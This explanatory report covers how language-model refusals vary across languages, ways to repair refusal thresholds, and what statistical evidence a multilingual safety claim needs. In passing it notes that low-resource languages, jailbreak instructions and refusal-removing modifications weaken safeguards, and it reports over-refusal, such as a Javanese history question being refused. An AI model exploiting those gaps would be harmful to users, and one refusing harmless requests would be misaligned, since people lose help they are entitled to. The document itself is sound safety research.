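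No study found by early December 2026 tests the threshold model directly. A direct test would require harmfulness scores and refusal rates for the same prompts in several languages, before and after the same compression or fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far the harmfulness direction moved during fine-tuning, but not how the scores changed in each language.

### Recalibration with a few examples

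If a model detects harm but its scores fall below the threshold, adjusting the threshold for each language should help. Aziz and colleagues used this idea to train a small classifier on activations from the ten high-resource languages, using ten directions instead of one. They then added 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, retrained the classifier and set its threshold. The method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier labels a new prompt harmful, and removes it when the label is harmless. The model's weights stay the same, and answers take about 1% to 2% longer to generate.

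The table shows selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, averaged over six low-resource languages.

| Model | Unmodified | High-resource examples only | With 32 + 32 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Gemma and Qwen improved a lot even without examples in the target language. Llama got worse without those examples and much better with them, so its threshold doesn't carry over from high-resource languages.

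Across all three models, the repair achieved an average selectivity of 54.5 points, compared with 34.0 for the unmodified models. Two rival methods that also alter activations, CAST and AdaSteer, averaged 33.6 and 6.8 with the same examples, so CAST made almost no difference on average and AdaSteer lowered selectivity. But AdaSteer averaged about 29 with the data its developers had released, so its 6.8 partly reflects how badly the method adapted to the new examples.

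Calibration in one low-resource language sometimes helps in another. Aziz and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier catches most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful. Gemma averaged 0.91 whether the calibration examples came from the target language or another low-resource one. When they came from another low-resource language, Qwen's average fell from 0.84 to 0.79 and Llama's from 0.80 to 0.63. Llama's average was then below the 0.70 that a classifier would score by flagging all 1,072 test prompts, 572 of which were harmful.

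Neither language family nor script predicted which languages could share examples. In Gemma, examples from almost any language gave near-perfect results in Swahili, while in Llama most did poorly in Burmese. A developer would have to test each pair of languages or, more simply, collect examples in every language. Someone would still have to write or check the prompts, though sixty-four is a small number.

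The failures that remain after the repair differ by model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that still went unrefused, so a better threshold could fix many of them. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model didn't refuse even with the direction added. Qwen did worst in Amharic, where it still failed to refuse more than half of all harmful requests, although the classifier flagged 84% of them. Some of those answers may have been nonsense, because the judge counted garbled text as a non-refusal. Recalibration can't fix the problem if a model is unable to write a sensible refusal in Amharic.

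The repair also worked on IndoSafety, the collection of subtler harmful prompts in Indonesian and regional languages. Refusal rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. This suggests that the models had detected much of the harm in these prompts but hadn't refused them. However, adding the direction to every prompt raised refusal by only another 2 to 4 points, and IndoSafety has no harmless prompts, so the result doesn't show how often the repaired models would refuse ordinary questions on similar topics.

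### Producing harmful answers

A model that doesn't refuse must still be able to write the harmful answer, and this ability also seems to be shared between languages. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that this ability depends on less than a thousandth of a percent of the model's weights. Their main claim is that different types of harm, such as malware and hate speech, rely on many of the same weights. In an appendix, they extend the test to ten languages.

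They used responses to harmful requests in English to identify the weights, then disabled those weights in three models. The harmfulness of the answers, scored from 0 to 1, fell in every language tested. Averaged over Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, it fell from 0.107 to 0.007 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.077 to 0.015 in Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.081 to 0.026 in Qwen2.5-32B. The percentage drop in the two Qwen models was somewhat smaller in these languages than in English. The starting scores were low, but disabling the weights also reduced harmfulness by more than 99% in all three models when the translated requests were combined with an English instruction designed to defeat refusals.

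The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, so recognizing harm and producing harmful output depend at least partly on different weights. A safeguard that limits harmful output may therefore not need the model to recognize every harmful request in a low-resource language such as Swahili. But the altered models also refused more harmless requests, and Orgad and colleagues don't consider the method ready for use.

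## What a multilingual safety guarantee would have to show

A developer who describes a model as safe in many languages could be making any of three claims:

- The model is safe in the languages the developer tested. This needs enough requests in each language, good translations and a separate count of failures for each language.
- The model is safe in every language it supports. This needs the same test in all of them, or a good reason to think that the untested languages resemble the tested ones.
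- The model stays safe after users compress or fine-tune it. This needs tests of the changed versions in every language the claim covers.

No model refuses every harmful request, so each claim also needs a description of the requests tested and a number, such as "fulfills fewer than 1% of harmful requests".

### How many requests a claim needs

Suppose a model fulfills a share p of harmful requests, and a tester tries n independent ones. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result can't rule out with 95% confidence:

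p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of n requests produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For MultiJail's 315 requests, that limit is about 1%. One failure among the 315 raises it to about 1.5%. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 requests with no failures.

Each language needs its own test in each version of the model. Fifty languages in four versions (say, at 16, 8 and 4 bits and after one kind of fine-tuning) make 200 combinations, which at 315 requests each comes to 63,000 requests. The 95% confidence holds only for each combination separately. If the true failure rate were right at the limit in all 200, about ten would pass by chance. Being 95% confident about all 200 together takes about 870 requests for each, or 174,000 in total.

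Requests in real test sets are seldom independent. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in ten African languages, with about 250 scenarios per language, each containing two harmful requests and two harmless ones. If a model had no failures on the roughly 500 harmful requests in one language, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.6%. But if the model always treats both harmful requests from a scenario alike, only about 250 of them are independent, and the limit is 1.2%.

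The same problem affects one of the best results in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. After safety training in twelve languages, Llama 3.1 70B fulfilled none of 1,400 harmful requests in English, Spanish or Portuguese, which suggests an upper limit of 0.2% on how often it fulfills such requests. The requests cover 14 kinds of crime in 10 styles of attack. If requests with the same crime and style succeed or fail together, at most 140 are independent, and the limit rises to about 2%. The same generator also produced the training and test requests, so the result is weak evidence about requests that people write themselves.

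Judging errors raise the limit further. If a judge catches only 80% of harmful answers, finding none in 315 answers gives a limit of 1.2% instead of 1%.

Even a correct limit on the failure rate applies only to the kind of request tested, and no test set is a random sample of what people ask. Test writers mostly choose plainly harmful requests in the standard variety of a language, while real users misspell words, mix languages and spread a request over a long conversation. Attackers keep trying until something works. If a model fails on 1% of requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

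### Averages and the worst language

With its refusals unaltered, Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled an average of 10.25% of the harmful requests in the same twelve-language test, but the rate was 0.60% in English and 34.55% in Latvian. An average over more languages can hide even larger differences. If a model failed on half of the requests in one language and on 1% in 49 others, its average failure rate would be about 2%.

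A very low average failure rate across a few languages limits how high the rate can be in any one of them. When every language has the same number of requests, the rate in one language can't exceed the average multiplied by the number of languages. If the average is 0.5%, the rate in any one language can be at most 3.5% when there are seven languages, but it can be as high as 25% when there are 50.

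Reporting only the worst language's result would exaggerate the problem. If the true failure rate were 5% in all 50 languages, the highest measured rate would be nearly 8% by chance alone in a test with 315 requests per language. A developer should publish the number of failures for every language and retest the worst few with new requests.

### Languages that nobody tested

Testing a random sample of languages could support a claim about the untested ones. Suppose a model is unsafe in five of its 50 supported languages. A random sample of ten would have a 31% chance of missing all five, and the sample would need 22 languages to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

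Developers and researchers test languages for which they can find translators and annotators, not a random sample. Azime and colleagues chose their ten languages partly by the availability of web text and qualified annotators. Languages that lack both are less likely to be tested and more likely to have problems, so clean results in tested languages probably make the untested ones look safer than they are.

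Testing one language in place of its relatives can also be unreliable. Lithuanian and Latvian are the only two living Baltic languages, yet the original Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled 15.4% of harmful requests in Lithuanian and 34.6% in Latvian. Among Slavic languages, the rate was 2.3% in Polish and 33.7% in Slovenian. Czech and Slovak, whose speakers can largely understand each other, had similar rates (13.0% and 12.2%), so very close relatives may be better substitutes.

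A developer could check an assumption like this before relying on it. For example, the developer could leave out each tested language in turn, predict its failure rate from its reading score and its closeness to the other tested languages, and compare the prediction with the actual rate. If the predictions are usually off by 10 percentage points, they can't support a claim that the failure rate in an untested language is below 1%.

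### Versions that users change

No developer can guarantee that an open model will stay safe after every possible change. For example, the public version of Llama 3.1 70B modified to remove refusals fulfilled an average of 67.9% of harmful requests in the twelve-language test, compared with 3.0% for the original.

Claims about particular changes to a model are more realistic. A claim about compression should state the method, the number of bits and the calibration text. A claim about fine-tuning should state the training data and its language, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Harmless fine-tuning made some model families more compliant and others less, so a test that finds no loss of safety in one model can't cover other models or training settings. A repaired model, such as one with a recalibrated refusal threshold, also needs its own test.

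The 3/n rule also works for new failures. Suppose a tester gives the same 315 requests to the original model and a 4-bit version, and the 4-bit version fulfills none that the original declined. With 95% confidence, compression then causes new failures on at most about 1% of such requests. Since answers can vary between runs, the tester should also run the original twice to see how many "new" failures appear without compression. As in any refusal test, the tester needs to check that the models understood the requests.

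### What developers and governments test

A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a new model. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results for single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. None of these languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs, and the list doesn't specify which variety of Arabic was tested.

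The model's answers were harmless 94.67% of the time through the API, the interface that other companies build on, and 99.53% of the time on Anthropic's site, claude.ai. The site adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, which cut the failure rate to about a tenth of the API's. A company that builds a product on the API therefore can't rely on the figure for claude.ai. The strict grading counted some answers that discouraged drug use as failures because they included practical details.

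The published table combines the seven languages. If each had the same number of requests, the failure rate in a single language could be as high as 37% through the API and 3.3% on claude.ai. The true API rates probably vary far less than that, but confirming this would require separate figures for each language.

Anthropic tested general knowledge in many more languages than the seven in its safety test. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on an exam in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. This is good evidence that the model is useful in many languages outside the safety test, but the fine-tuning studies found that knowledge scores predict refusal poorly. These figures are also for a model that already has a successor, Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

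Developers are aware of the wider problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a brief on testing for weapons and cyberattack risks in several languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) lists dialect, mixed languages and changes of script among the things that can alter a model's behavior. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

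The broadest government test is a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. Vij and colleagues report that the participants gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, about 700 prompts in each of ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Native speakers checked the translations and judged the answers. Results in languages other than English were within roughly 10% to 15% of the English results, and protection was weakest against jailbreaks.

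That margin is much too wide to support a claim of 1%. The exercise used only 100 prompts per language on violent crime, some of them harmless, so even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been at least 3%. The participants mainly wanted to develop a common method, and they warn that the findings are only indicative. They also published most of what another tester would need to repeat the exercise, including the prompts.

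The same network's third exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* page. Agents should also be tested in low-resource languages, because Nawal and colleagues found a large gap in commercial models once the models could fetch web pages.

### Safety filters as a second layer

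A developer can also place a separate filter before or after a model to block harmful requests or answers. In principle, this could protect speakers of a language in which the model itself rarely refuses harmful requests. Azime and colleagues tested whether existing filters can tell harmful requests from harmless ones in their ten African languages.

The evaluation used a weighted F1 score, which reflects both missed harm and false alarms. About half of the requests were harmful, so random guessing would score about 50%. Nearly half of the specialized filters scored 53.1% or lower. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the other filters more often flagged harmless ones. General-purpose models prompted to do the same job did better. The best open one, a 9-billion-parameter model adapted to African languages, scored 90.6%.

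Azime and colleagues also trained a filter with 270 million weights, which is small enough to run almost anywhere. It performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. However, the AI model Grok 3 generated both the training and test scenarios, so the filter may do worse on requests that people write.

How much a filter could help depends on the model behind it. Azime and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how safely several models responded, on a scale from 0 to 100:

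| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

The judge may favor GPT-5.6 Luna, which comes from the same developer, but that can't explain the large gaps in the two open models at the bottom. These models most need a filter, but anyone who downloads their weights can run them without one. Evidence about a filter therefore supports a claim about a hosted service much better than a claim about an open model.

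A filter may also fail on the same requests as the model. Suppose the model fulfills 10% of harmful requests and the filter misses 20%. If their failures are independent, 2% get through. If the filter misses every request that the model would fulfill, perhaps because both misread the same Yoruba idiom, all 10% get through. A developer therefore needs to test the model and filter together.

### Wrongly refused users and narrower claims

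False alarms matter more in ordinary use than in a test where half the requests are harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 5% of harmless ones would block 90 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones out of every 100,000. About 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

Lucas and colleagues argue that speakers of low-resource languages get both more harmful answers and more needless refusals. They give the example of a student who asks in Javanese about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66 and gets a refusal, while the same question in English gets a helpful answer. They attribute this to a 2024 study, so it may not hold for current models. They also cite their own newer work, in which detection of harmful content became substantially less accurate across 50 English dialects.

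Every safety claim should therefore come with the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, measured in the same language and version. Testing as many harmless requests as harmful ones would double the number of answers from 63,000 to 126,000. If a native speaker needs two minutes to judge each answer, that is 4,200 hours of work, or 84 hours per language, plus the time to translate the requests. A large developer can afford this for 50 languages. Finding qualified people may be harder than paying them, and small research groups can't easily do either. Azime and colleagues had to limit their refusal tests to selected models because of the cost.

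A limit of 0.1% would take almost ten times as much work, and a claim about all supported languages, dialects and common forms of compression would take even more. Developers could avoid this work by blocking every language they haven't tested, but that would deprive people of a useful service just because evidence is missing.

It seems better to make a narrower claim and state its limits. For example, a developer could write (the results here are invented): "In Swahili and Yoruba, both at 16 bits and after 4-bit AWQ quantization, the model fulfilled none of 315 harmful requests and refused at most 4 of 315 harmless ones. We have not tested Hausa, any dialects or any fine-tuned versions." A clinic that wanted to use the model in Hausa would then know it needed to run its own test.
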